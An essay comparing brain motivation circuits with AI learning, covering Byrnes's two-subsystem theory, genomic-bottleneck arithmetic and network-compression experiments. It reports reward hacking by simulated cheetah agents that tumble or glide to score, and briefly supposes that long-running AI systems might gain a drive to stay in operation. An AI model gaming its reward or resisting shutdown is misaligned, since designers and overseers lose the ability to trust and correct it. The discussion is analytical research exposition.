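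In the next post, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a tax program that lists which form to attach for which state, because both contain many specific rules that have little to do with one another. When the animal is cold, the subsystem raises goosebumps. When the animal is undernourished, the subsystem produces hunger, slows growth and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. Byrnes admits he is oversimplifying, but suggests that a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so their similar cortices learn very different things.

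He also has a good argument that the genome would need separate hardware for motivation and learned intelligence. Mice innately flee from a dark shape that expands overhead, so the genome must connect a detector for that shape to a circuit for running away. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, no gene can specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent expanding dark shapes, or whether any will, so the detector has to be somewhere else. Mammals do have a second visual system, in a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus, and separate pathways for taste and smell. On this account an animal needs both sets of senses, although the neuroscientist David Linden has cited the duplication as an example of clumsy design by evolution. The argument depends on the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch.

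### Does the cortex start out empty?

Newborn babies provide some of the evidence. The developmental psychologists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. If so, other parts of the brain must produce the useful things that newborns do. But experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns stick out theirs. Babies also learn quickly. Byrnes calculates that a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds of experience, and some learning may happen in the womb.

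Experiments on ferrets show how far the input to the cortex determines what it does. For *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000), Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the hearing pathway on one side of the brain, bringing visual signals to the auditory cortex. The ferrets learned to go to one place after a sound and to another after a light. When a light reached only the rewired side of the brain, they went to the place for light. The auditory cortex on that side had come to support vision, though the ferrets saw less sharply than normal with it.

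This supports cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all areas of cortex run roughly the same algorithm. Byrnes argues that anyone who accepts uniformity should also accept learning from scratch. The adult cortex handles vision, language and planning, and if one algorithm does all this, the differences between areas must come from what each has learned.

A reader of the post objected that the cortex has too much order from the beginning. In animals that have never seen anything, neurons in the visual cortex already respond to edges at particular angles and form orderly maps. Edges have been around for as long as eyes have, so evolution could have prepared the cortex for them. Byrnes replied that a learner can be biased towards certain patterns without already knowing them, as image-recognition networks are when engineers build them to look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. This addresses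 the general objection better than it explains the recordings, which found neurons that were already selective, not just a bias. He also mentions that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina might train the cortex before the eyes open.

The dispute over whether the cortex learns from scratch matters less for drives than for Byrnes's own theory. Perceptual content, such as a neuron's response to a vertical edge, is not a drive, so the cortex could inherit a good deal of it while the circuits behind hunger and fear lie elsewhere. Pinker and Tooby think that motivation is separate from intelligence, but Byrnes lists both among those who would reject a cortex that learns from scratch. They belong to a tradition in evolutionary psychology that holds that people have many innate mental modules.

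### Animals and children without a cortex

If drives originate outside the cortex, an animal without a cortex should still have them. Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sue Hamilton tested this in *Species-typical behavior of hamsters deprived from birth of the neocortex* (1981). The neocortex is the six-layered sheet that makes up most of a mammal's cortex. Hamsters that lost it at birth grew normally and showed the usual hamster behaviours, including play, mating and care of their young. Other researchers have found that rats without a cortex can still mate. Rats that lose their cortex in infancy suckle normally and grow into healthy adults, whereas adults that lose it are hard to keep healthy for the first few weeks afterwards.

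These results are good evidence that the basic drives do not originate in the neocortex. But they don't show that drives can work without the learning subsystem, because the hamsters still had a striatum, a cerebellum and the older parts of the cortex. When Murphy, MacLean and Hamilton also destroyed the cortex along the midline of the brain, the hamsters did not develop play and were poor mothers. This is a problem for the view that every social instinct lies below the cortex. Byrnes could say that play and mothering need learned skills as well as a drive, and that the operation removed the skills, but the experiment can't show whether the hamsters lost the skills or the drive itself.

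Bjorn Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) describes children with hydranencephaly, who lose most of both cerebral hemispheres before birth. The children he observed were awake and responsive. They smiled and laughed when pleased, cried or arched their backs when displeased, and preferred some people, toys and tunes to others. Merker's subject was consciousness, and his evidence came from observation and family reports, not controlled experiments.

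The children's emotional reactions fit the idea that basic likes and dislikes come from below the cortex. Their preferences fit less easily, because a child has to learn who is familiar. Some cortex usually survives, as does the cerebellum, and either might do this learning. If neither does, structures on the steering side can learn more than the two-subsystem picture allows.

### Where the brain keeps its variety of cells

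In December 2023 two teams published atlases of the cells in the whole mouse brain. Both measured which genes were active in each of millions of cells, grouped cells with similar gene activity into clusters, and located the clusters in slices of brain. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, found 5,322 clusters in about 4 million cells. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, found 4,998 clusters in about 4.4 million cell nuclei. In each atlas, at least 97 percent of the clusters were neurons.

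Both teams found the greatest variety of neurons below the cortex. Langlieb and colleagues found the most in the midbrain, which is the top of the brainstem, followed by the hypothalamus and then the lower brainstem. Yao and colleagues also found the most clusters in these regions, although they had sampled far more cells from the cortex. We would expect this pattern if the genome builds the hypothalamus and brainstem out of many specialised circuits and builds the cortex by repeating one general design. It is also reassuring that the teams agreed despite using different techniques and different rules for separating clusters.

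Whether the lower brain regions have more varied cells than the cortex depends on how variety is measured. Yao and colleagues found that clusters within the hypothalamus, midbrain or hindbrain resembled one another more than clusters within the cortex did. A single area of cortex also contains more clusters than many of the small cell groups in the hypothalamus. The lower regions have so many clusters in total because they consist of a great many small groups, each with its own types. Many of those types probably have nothing to do with motivation. For example, the brainstem circuit for swallowing, which contracts dozens of muscles in order while keeping track of breathing, is innate and specialised but is not a drive. The atlases therefore support the idea that the genome puts most of its detailed specifications below the cortex, but motivation is only part of what it specifies there.

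Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who were among the authors of the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues, went further in a preprint of February 2026, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026). They adopt the learning and steering subsystems and claim that cell types become more numerous at different rates in each. If N is the number of neurons and T the number of cell types, their claim has the form

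T = cN^b

where c is a constant and b determines how fast the number of types rises. In the learning subsystem, they claim, b is below 1, so that regions with many more neurons have few additional types. In the steering subsystem b is above 1, so that the number of types rises faster than the number of neurons. Their text gives no values for b. To illustrate, if b were 0.1, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.3 times as many types, and if b were 1.2 it would have about 16 times as many. A value above 1 could hold only over a limited range, since a region cannot have more types of neuron than neurons.

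Chen and Macosko think that evolution enlarged the human cortex by adding more copies of the same units, and improved the steering subsystem by inventing new cell types. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it is not independent support for Byrnes, because they credit him with inspiring the subsystem concept and thank him for help during the writing. They also sorted the brain's regions into learning and steering before comparing them, so a difference in b between the two groups cannot show that they drew the boundary in the right place. Their plot of neurons against cell types covers regions of the mouse brain, so it is only indirect evidence about how any region changed over evolution.

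### The reptile brain

Murphy's colleague MacLean is best known for the theory of the triune brain, which holds that evolution added a "limbic system" for emotion to a reptilian brain for instinct, and then added the neocortex for reason. In *Your brain is not an onion with a tiny reptile inside* (2020), Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen criticised psychologists for still teaching this theory. Fish, reptiles and mammals share the same main divisions of the brain, which evolution enlarged and modified in different ways in each lineage rather than adding new layers.

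Byrnes also calls the triune theory rubbish, and Chen and Macosko cite the critique with approval. They reply that learning and steering are divided by function, not evolutionary age. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had a simple forerunner of the cortex that learned and a simple hypothalamus that steered it. In fruit flies, smells reach both a learning centre called the mushroom body and a separate area that handles innate responses.

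This reply succeeds because Cesario and colleagues refute only a claim about the order in which parts of the brain appeared. Chen and Macosko also count compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives. If they are right, siding with the new brain against the old, as Hawkins urges, would mean rejecting those drives too.

Researchers still use evolutionary history to explain the cell atlases, but their accounts conflict. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower regions have many similar, dedicated cell types because these regions handle survival and are older, so evolution has left them largely unchanged, while cell types in the upper regions diversified faster. Chen and Macosko claim nearly the reverse, that the steering subsystem keeps gaining new types while the learning subsystem has kept roughly the same number. The atlases fit more than one explanation, but comparing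 the same regions across many species should show which is right.

### Where the boundary runs

If function decides where a brain structure belongs, the place of several structures between the cortex and the brainstem is unsettled, because neuroscientists disagree about what they do.

- The amygdala is the hardest to place. Hawkins puts it in the old brain, while Byrnes puts it in the learning subsystem. Yao and colleagues found that cells of the extended amygdala, a set of structures continuous with it, resemble those of the hypothalamus and brainstem in their organisation. Langlieb and colleagues found an especially large variety of cells in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which belongs to the extended amygdala.
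- Byrnes, Chen and Macosko all place the striatum on the learning side. The atlas by Yao and colleagues fits this, because the striatum has widespread and distinctive cell types, as the cortex does. But the striatum also contains the nucleus accumbens, which is central to how strongly animals want things.
- Chen and Macosko put the whole pallidum in the steering subsystem. Byrnes puts parts of it there and thinks other parts could go either way.

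Everybody puts the hypothalamus on one side of the division and the visual cortex on the other, but these disagreements show that "function" is not yet a precise criterion. Byrnes's test, whether a structure can do anything useful before it has learned, is clear in principle but hard to apply to the amygdala. It would require finding out what the amygdala's neurons contribute in an animal with no relevant experience, and newborn animals are hard to study, so calling the division functional does not settle where the amygdala belongs. The evidence for separate anatomy is therefore good for structures like the hypothalamus and visual cortex, and weak for intermediate ones like the amygdala.

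### Drives that change with experience

Drive circuits in the hypothalamus also learn, at least in a limited way. Male mice that win several fights become more aggressive. Stagkourakis, Spigolon, Liu and Anderson (2020), in *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*, found that winning strengthens certain connections onto neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus, the region where artificial stimulation makes mice attack. Using light to strengthen these connections increased the aggression that mice gained from winning, and weakening the connections reduced it. About a quarter of the mice did not become more aggressive after winning, though all the mice were genetically identical. These mice had less testosterone, and giving them more made them respond to winning.

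The hypothalamus also adjusts other drives. Rats that have repeatedly been dangerously short of salt develop a larger appetite for it. Byrnes replies that a circuit can store a number without learning from scratch. The mouse's connections work like a counter of the fights it has won, and an inherited rule makes the mouse more aggressive as the count rises. A cortex learning to recognise faces has to set an enormous number of connections and would probably do better with more of them, whereas a counter would gain nothing from being larger.

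The reply is convincing for these cases. Winning fights made the mice readier to attack without teaching them what an attack is. The useful distinction is between adjusting the strength of a drive and acquiring knowledge, regardless of the evolutionary age of the hypothalamus. But a defender could describe any change in the hypothalamus as a counter after the fact. Byrnes accepts that there is a grey area in principle but says that every example he has met falls clearly on one side. Researchers could test this by looking for a circuit in the hypothalamus that comes to respond to something arbitrary, such as one particular individual, without relying on signals from the cortex or striatum.

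The connections that changed in the mice start in an area on the border of the amygdala and the hippocampus, both of which Byrnes places in the learning subsystem, so the change took place where the two subsystems meet. The change also means that experience can make a drive stronger in one mouse than in another with the same genes.

### Motivation in a working brain

The strongest reason to doubt that motivation and intelligence operate separately is evidence from damage to the cortex. In 1983 the neurologists Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman whose stroke affected the inner surface of her left frontal lobe, including the anterior cingulate cortex. She lay awake in bed, hardly moving or speaking. After she recovered, she said she had been able to follow conversations but had felt no will to reply, and nothing had mattered to her. She is only one patient, and the stroke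 also damaged neighbouring areas, but doctors have seen similar states in other people with similar damage.

The patient's hypothalamus and brainstem were intact, so a source of drives was not enough to make her act. Dividing the brain by function instead of age does not resolve the problem, because she lost motivation through damage to the cortex. Byrnes could answer that the cingulate cortex learns what is worth doing from the steering subsystem's rewards, and that the stroke destroyed what it had learned. That answer is consistent with separate origins for drives and learned intelligence, but not with Hawkins's comparison of the neocortex to a map with no values in it, because removing part of a map should not remove the traveller's desire to go anywhere.

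In *On the relationship between emotion and cognition*, Luiz Pessoa (2008), a neuroscientist who studies emotion, argues that complex behaviour depends on networks of many brain areas working together, and that no area in these networks is specifically emotional or cognitive. Scientists tend to think of the amygdala as emotional and the prefrontal cortex as cognitive. Heavily connected areas, which he calls hubs, combine the two kinds of information.

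Unlike Cesario and colleagues, Pessoa objects to the functional division itself, so appealing to function doesn't answer him. A better answer is that Byrnes draws a different division, between inherited signals and learned content, and on his account an ordinary emotion such as embarrassment involves both. The networks Pessoa describes could be the two subsystems working together. If so, his argument is compatible with the subsystems having separate origins, but it counts heavily against the view that intelligence is in one part of the adult brain and motivation in another.

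Byrnes's theory requires the steering and learning subsystems to work closely together. The steering subsystem has no concept of debt or popularity, yet people care about both. Adam Marblestone, a researcher who finds the theory persuasive, explains in Asterisk magazine how Byrnes accounts for this. Groups of cells that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, probably in the striatum, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, such as trigger crying or flight. At first, they might predict crying only from pain. As the learning subsystem acquires concepts, the predictors start responding to those too, and the steering subsystem reacts to their predictions. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague therefore feels ashamed, although no gene encodes the concept of a colleague. Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details", and nobody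 has yet identified the full set of predictors it requires.

Songbirds provide better evidence that what an animal learns can affect reward itself. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises until it can match it. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to the song or further from it, and these signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. The bird inherits the urge to copy, but the reward depends on a comparison with a song it has heard. Researchers have not worked out how the brain makes this comparison.

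Byrnes thinks that a learner, in turn, needs some innate drives to become intelligent at all, and that curiosity is the most likely one. Programs that learned by trial and error made little progress at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge until researchers found ways to make them explore, such as rewarding them for finding something new. He adds that curiosity alone might leave a learner absorbed in the shapes of clouds, and that human babies also inherit a tendency to attend to faces and speech. A mature system might no longer need the curiosity drive, because it would have learned that looking for information is useful.

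An individual drive can be missing without much loss of intelligence. Byrnes gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who lack some social instincts but understand the world well. But nobody has observed an intelligent animal with no drives at all. If Byrnes is right about curiosity, a system built with only the learning subsystem would not learn enough to become intelligent. Language models are a possible exception, since they learn a great deal without any built-in curiosity, but they learn from text that curious people wrote and engineers selected.

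## What does the genomic bottleneck show, and what does it say about drives?

Byrnes's theory assumes that the genome specifies drive circuits in detail and leaves most of the brain to learn. One reason to expect this division is that a genome holds far too little information to specify every connection in a large brain. Zador, who wrote the Terminator essay with LeCun, calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules that evolution selected, and that a cleverer learning algorithm is unlikely to explain how newborn animals cope so well.

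The paper is about innate abilities in general, and drives are only one of the things an animal inherits. It still matters to the argument that AI will have no drives, because Zador's description of how AI systems get their abilities is hard to reconcile with what he and LeCun wrote a month later.

### Why a genome cannot list the brain's connections

The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the units of DNA. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 GB. Zador rounds this up to 1 GB.

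The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in all. A list of them would have to name the neuron at the far end of each one. Every bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one neuron out of 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. The whole list would need

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

Specifying every connection in the brain would take about 600,000 times the information the genome can hold, even if the genome described nothing else in the body. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly more than his own figures give. The estimate depends on what one counts, but *Lost in translation* allows only one bit for each connection and still arrives at more than 10,000 times the genome's capacity.

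A genome can specify every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which would take 302 × 302, or about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. The worms' wiring is largely the same across an inbred strain.

A mammal's genome has to contain rules for wiring the brain rather than a list of every connection. The short rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" could wire a grid of any size, though the grid would not do much. Real brains use more elaborate rules. For example, growing nerve fibres find their targets partly by the molecules on the surface of other cells, and the cortex seems to repeat similar modules many times.

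The genome is too small to list every connection in an arbitrary brain, but it could describe a small part of one in detail. For a circuit of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 connections each, a list at 37 bits per connection would take 37 million bits, or about 0.6 percent of the genome. Activating 800 AgRP neurons is enough to make a mouse eat, so some drive circuits may well be that small. The genome can describe them in even fewer bits by specifying which types of cell connect.

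This favors the evolution of small circuits specified in detail and large ones built by general rules, which fits the contrast between the hypothalamus and the cortex. But it doesn't explain why motivation would be in the small circuits and knowledge in the large ones. Swallowing is a skill, and it also depends on a small, detailed circuit.

Genomes vary enormously in size, so it is doubtful that lack of space limits them. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large as the human one. Zador mentions this himself and concludes that a small genome may be an advantage, because it forces the wiring rules to be general. A sceptic could conclude instead that if evolution had room to spare and still left most knowledge out of the genome, something other than space kept it out. One candidate is mutation. It damages every useful stretch of DNA, and natural selection has to keep removing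 the damage, so extra instructions are a burden even when there is room for them. The calculation holds either way, since a genome 40 times larger would still be about 15,000 times too small for a full list of the brain's connections, but the claim that the shortage of space itself shaped the brain is less secure.

### What animals inherit

Zador's case for innate behaviour starts with how little time young animals have to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. By contrast, engineers used more than 10 million labelled examples to train one system to answer questions about images. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many answers.

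His best example is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups of one species raised by foster mothers of another still dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so the difference must come from their genes or from something that happened before fostering.

He also explains why evolution would favour this. If one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth and another starts at 50 percent and needs a month of learning to catch up, then, all else being equal, more of the first species will survive the month and they will breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it leads to better performance in the end, as it may when the surroundings change quickly.

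None of this separates drives from other inherited traits. Zador's examples include skills such as walking, perceptual abilities such as telling faces apart, and attractions such as a shark's to blood. A colt's ability to walk doesn't give it a motive to go anywhere. The deer mouse example is ambiguous because the genes could supply a digging technique, an urge to keep digging until the tunnel reaches a certain length, or both. Zador comes closest to describing a drive with a hypothetical fruit-eating animal that might inherit a tendency to look for trees but would have to learn where the fruit groves are.

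This example also fits his view that there is no sharp line between innate and learned behaviour. Rat pups form a map of their surroundings in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, which suggests that the ability to make maps is innate, but the content of each map has to come from exploring the place. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces to other things when they first see them, but have to learn which face belongs to whom. If drives are similar, evolution could supply a general attraction and experience could determine its objects, so the question of whether a particular want is innate or learned would have no single answer.

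### A small network that builds a large one

Zador and three colleagues later used artificial networks to test whether a short set of instructions can produce a network that works before it has learned anything (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). A large network, which stood for the brain, did a task such as recognising handwritten digits. A much smaller network, which stood for the genome, generated the large one's connections.

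In the digit network each neuron had a label of ten binary digits, which the researchers compared to a set of molecular tags on a cell's surface. To set the strength of a connection, they fed the labels of the two neurons into the small network, and its output was the strength. Running through every pair of neurons produced the whole of the large network. Training then alternated between the two:

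1. The researchers trained the large network on the task for a short time.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the large network's new connection strengths.
3. They used the small network's output as the large network's new starting point, and went back to step 1.

They repeated this 500 times. The small network had too few adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, to memorise every connection, so it could succeed only by finding regularities in them. The researchers then measured how well a newly generated large network performed on images that neither network had used in training.

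| Task | Compression | Correct before any training | Correct after full training without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time in each task. For digits, the compression was 322-fold, with a small network of about 2,000 parameters generating a large one of 636,000. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, the large network did no better than chance, so the small network had captured more than the overall mix of strong and weak connections. CIFAR-10, a harder task, uses colour photographs of things like airplanes, cars and cats.

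The researchers had hoped that compression would keep what was generally useful and discard what was specific to one task. At first it did not. A network that began with an innate ability to recognise digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random connections, as though it had to unlearn digits first. The researchers attributed this to the simplicity of both tasks.

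The network that started with an ability to recognise photographs did better, learning to read house numbers about as quickly as one that began with all the original connections, although it had inherited 92 times fewer parameters. Most of the general knowledge was in the early layers, which detect simple features. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 percent correct after about 3.2 passes through the training images, and the uncompressed version after about 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning.

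However, compression did not make the network learn faster on the original task. The compressed CIFAR-10 network started with a higher score, then improved along the same curve as a network that had reached that score by training from scratch. Innate structure only gave the network a head start in this experiment, whereas Zador's 2019 paper had presented it as a way to learn faster.

### The cheetah that ran properly

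The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward. In the video game BeamRider, performance before training remained excellent at compressions up to about 3,500-fold. The most interesting result came from a simulated two-legged cheetah rewarded for moving forward quickly without using too much force.

Uncompressed cheetah networks often learned odd movements, such as tumbling on the head or gliding on the back, that earned about as much reward as running. The researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. With 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran conventionally from the start, and none of the compressed networks tumbled or flipped over.

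They then increased the simulated gravity by half. Both the compressed and uncompressed networks did badly at first. The compressed ones recovered within several hundred attempts, but the uncompressed ones took much longer because their sliding and tumbling did not work well under the new gravity. Compression seems to have favoured simple solutions, which in this case were also more adaptable.

That is useful evidence about how a limit on inherited information affects behaviour, but the experiment was small. The uncompressed network had only about 6,000 parameters, and its 4.9-fold compression is far smaller than the 600,000-fold compression for the human brain. The experiment also does not show that compression prevents reward hacking in general. If the simplest way to get a high score were to cheat, a preference for simple solutions would presumably favour cheating.

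The researchers argue on theoretical grounds that much larger compressions are possible. Ten binary digits can label about 1,000 neurons and twenty about a million, so the smallest network that can tell the neurons apart grows very slowly as the brain grows. This sets a minimum size for the artificial genome, but doesn't guarantee that a genome of that size could build a working brain.

### What the model leaves out

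Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error and adjusts all of them to reduce it. Natural selection involves no such calculation. Variations arise in many individuals, and the individuals that reproduce pass theirs on.

Their procedure also copied what the large network had learned back into the small one. In mice, this would mean that an animal's experience rewrote the genes it passed on, as in Lamarckian inheritance. The researchers acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, but argue that the overall effect resembles that of natural selection. They point to the Baldwin effect, in which animals that learn something useful quickly have more offspring, and over many generations the behaviour comes to need less learning. This explanation is plausible, but they did not simulate the Baldwin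 effect.

The experiments therefore show that small genomes for capable networks exist and that gradient descent can find them, but not that mutation and selection could. *Complex computation from developmental priors*, which studies how wiring rules can produce networks suited to a task, notes that researchers have not yet reproduced evolution's inventiveness in a systematic method for discovering powerful network designs.

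For drives, the more important omission is the reward. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the small network encoded only a *policy*, a mapping from situations to actions. The engineers wrote the reward for speed separately, and it never passed through the bottleneck. The simulated cheetah therefore inherited a way of running but no reward for running. An animal's genome also has to specify what counts as reward, since nobody outside the animal supplies it. One could extend the model by making the small network generate a reward function too, then testing whether a cheetah with an inherited reward adapts to a new body or world better than one with an inherited gait. The 2024 paper does not attempt this.

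### Is training like learning or like evolution?

Zador writes that in animals, two processes extract regularities from the world. Evolution works over generations, guided by how many offspring each individual leaves, and learning works within a lifetime. An artificial network has no genome and usually starts with random connections, so a single training process has to supply everything an animal would get from both. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning" for training a network on labelled examples.

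This weakens the premise that AI training reproduces only the mechanisms of learning. If training also plays the role of evolution, it could in principle give a system lasting tendencies, as evolution did for animals.

Zador could reply that training and evolution reward different things. Evolution favours whatever leads to offspring, so it produces a fear of predators, but fear would not help a network trained to label photographs. That is a good reason not to expect a survival drive in a photograph classifier. It is a weaker reason for systems that act in the world over long periods, where staying in operation may improve the score. The reply also abandons the original argument, because it makes the absence of drives depend on what people train a system to do rather than on the absence of evolved circuits.

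Zador also notes that evolution can change the brain's wiring only through the genome, whereas learning can change connections directly. This may partly explain why animals' drive circuits are compact and sit apart from the cortex. A network that engineers train in one piece has no similar constraint, so if it acquired a drive-like disposition, the connections that store its knowledge might also store the disposition. Failing to find anything like a hypothalamus in such a network would then be weak evidence that it lacks drives.

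### Does intelligence need innate structure?

In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein took the opposite approach to Zador's. They argued that a network with a huge number of parameters can learn to act well by fitting a huge number of examples, without discovering simple rules. It handles new cases by interpolating between similar ones it has seen. They compared this to evolution, which also fits organisms to their surroundings by brute force and without understanding. If they are right, either a tight bottleneck or a large enough supply of examples can produce a capable brain.

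In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that nobody could build a machine that could build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher. Scaling up existing methods seemed unlikely to him to match even a mouse or a spider. He proposed mouse-level intelligence as the next goal, since human language and reasoning might be a small further step once the foundations were in place.

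As of 2026, the part about language and reasoning has held up poorly. Language models hold conversations on almost any subject, write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems, and they learned to do so without first matching the abilities of a mouse. Their progress came mostly from larger networks, more data and more computing power, though engineers also changed the training methods. Much of their training consists of predicting the next piece of text, which needs no human labels. This is closer to LeCun's view, quoted in Zador's paper, that learning without labels makes up most of intelligence.

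Zador's examples of physical skill have held up better. Robotics companies have published videos of robots loading dishwashers, so that example no longer holds as stated, although a company's video is weak evidence of how a robot would do in an unfamiliar kitchen. It is harder to point to a machine that builds a nest from whatever twigs it finds or stalks a live animal through undergrowth. This pattern fits the roboticist Hans Moravec's remark, quoted with approval by Zador, that abstract thought only seems hard to people because it is a recent skill, whereas perception and movement rest on a billion years of evolution.

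This history undermines Zador's conclusion that only a machine with a structure like a brain's could match human abilities, but it doesn't affect his arithmetic. The systems that succeeded learned far more from data than any animal does, so their training data and score take on more of the role that evolution has in animals. That makes his remark about supervised evolution more important.

### How could genes aim a drive at a concept?

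Hunger can work through signals whose positions are the same in everybody, such as hormones that act on receptors on AgRP neurons. People also want friends and fear disgrace and death, but they learn what these things are during life. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that genes cannot directly aim a drive at such a learned concept. Turner begins with engineers who want an AI that values trees. The trained AI will probably have something like a concept of a tree, but the engineers cannot know beforehand which parts of the network will encode it. They therefore cannot write a program in advance that finds the concept and rewards the AI for thinking of more trees.

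Turner thinks the genome is in the same position with respect to the cortex. If the cortex learns from scratch, the concept of death will not form at a predictable *neural address*, so no inherited circuit can detect that a person is thinking about death and respond with fear. He concludes the same about thoughts of seeking power, cheating on a partner or being outranked. But the genome can use signals that arrive at fixed addresses. For example, Turner allows that it could wire a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina and have the detector trigger a reward.

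This limit differs from the one in Zador's arithmetic. A genome of any size would face it, because the difficulty is predicting where a concept will be. But the two are connected. *Lost in translation* concludes from the shortage of information in the genome that much of the brain's functional organisation cannot be the same in everyone, which makes fixed locations for complex concepts less likely.

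Turner also considers whether concepts might reliably form at the same positions relative to one another, so that a circuit could locate "person" from the visual areas. He argues that this would fail in people blind from birth, whose functional areas develop very differently, yet they care about other people as much as anyone. A reader objected that the brain can process something in a different place without processing it in a different way. The objection is fair, because nobody knows how the brain stores a concept such as "person". Turner put the chance that genes directly reach several interesting mental events at about 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after a discussion, and then lowered it to 3 percent.

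### Byrnes's spider

Byrnes agrees that this is a real problem, and Turner's post refers to an earlier one in which Byrnes described it. But Byrnes thinks that evolution found a way round it. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a later post of his, explains how with a fear of spiders:

1. The brainstem has a crude innate detector for things that move like a spider. Some harmless creatures, such as centipedes, set it off, and it misses a venomous spider that sits still.
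2. When the detector fires, it triggers a bodily alarm and pulls the person's attention to whatever set it off.
3. One of the learning circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors learns to predict the alarm from what the cortex is representing at that moment.
4. Afterwards the circuit can trigger the alarm by itself, for example when somebody says that there is a spider behind you.

The genome doesn't need to specify which neurons will come to represent spiders, because the crude detector trains a circuit that identifies them. This requires attention to shift to the spider. Otherwise, if someone were daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider ran past, the learning circuit would connect the alarm to her.

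Byrnes thinks concern for other people develops in a similar way. In his view, innate detectors for human faces, voices and movement trigger a signal that another person is present. Learned circuits extend that signal to people one is only thinking about, and further circuits respond to what those people seem to feel. He is very confident about innate detectors and learned predictors, but much less so about his account of particular social instincts, which he calls speculative and oversimplified at best. He does not claim to know which neurons carry out most of these steps.

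The salt experiment gives some support to the general idea, because an innate appetite for salt made a learned cue attractive. Taste reaches the brainstem by fixed routes, so an inherited circuit could evaluate it without any information about levers. But a taste is much closer to sensory input than a concept such as disgrace, and the experiment doesn't show how far the method extends.

### How much do Turner and Byrnes disagree?

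The genomic bottleneck shows less than the title of Turner's post suggests. In the discussion below the post, his collaborator Quintin Pope explained that genes can still influence what people want by roundabout means, such as rewarding the sensations that go with sex. A commenter complained that people might disagree about which means are roundabout and which are direct. Byrnes's spider circuit is an example. It contains no inherited detector for the concept of a spider, as Turner says, but the genome contributes a crude detector, a rule for directing attention and a learning circuit in the right place, and most people's alarm ends up attached to roughly the right thing.

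Several other commenters proposed similar methods. One pointed to imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick follows the first large moving thing that stays close by, normally its mother, and then learns to recognise her in detail. If a person or a glider is there instead, the chick follows that, as one would expect if the innate part is crude. Turner replied that imprinting relies on what the chick sees, so it doesn't show that genes can reach an abstract concept. Another suggestion was that genes might pick out a concept by examples, searching the adult brain for the neurons that respond most to a few stored images of trees. Turner replied in the same way. He thought such ideas sound plausible but usually fail when people try them.

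Another criticism was that evolution built circuits for controlling the body long before the cortex existed. If the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, then concepts that matter for survival become linked to those old circuits as they form. For example, thinking of a dangerous armed man can make the heart race. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gave genes access to abstract concepts. A racing heart doesn't settle the question, because Byrnes's learned predictors would also produce one.

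*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics, the study of how far genetic differences explain differences between people, to criticise the wider theory behind Turner's post. But even strong evidence that values are heritable would be compatible with Turner's view. Genes that make someone more easily frightened, or make approval more rewarding, would change what that person came to value without encoding any of the concepts involved. One commenter on the criticism guessed that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the innate reward circuitry, and millions or billions to describe an adult's desires. Nobody has measured either, but Byrnes's theory implies a ratio of that sort.

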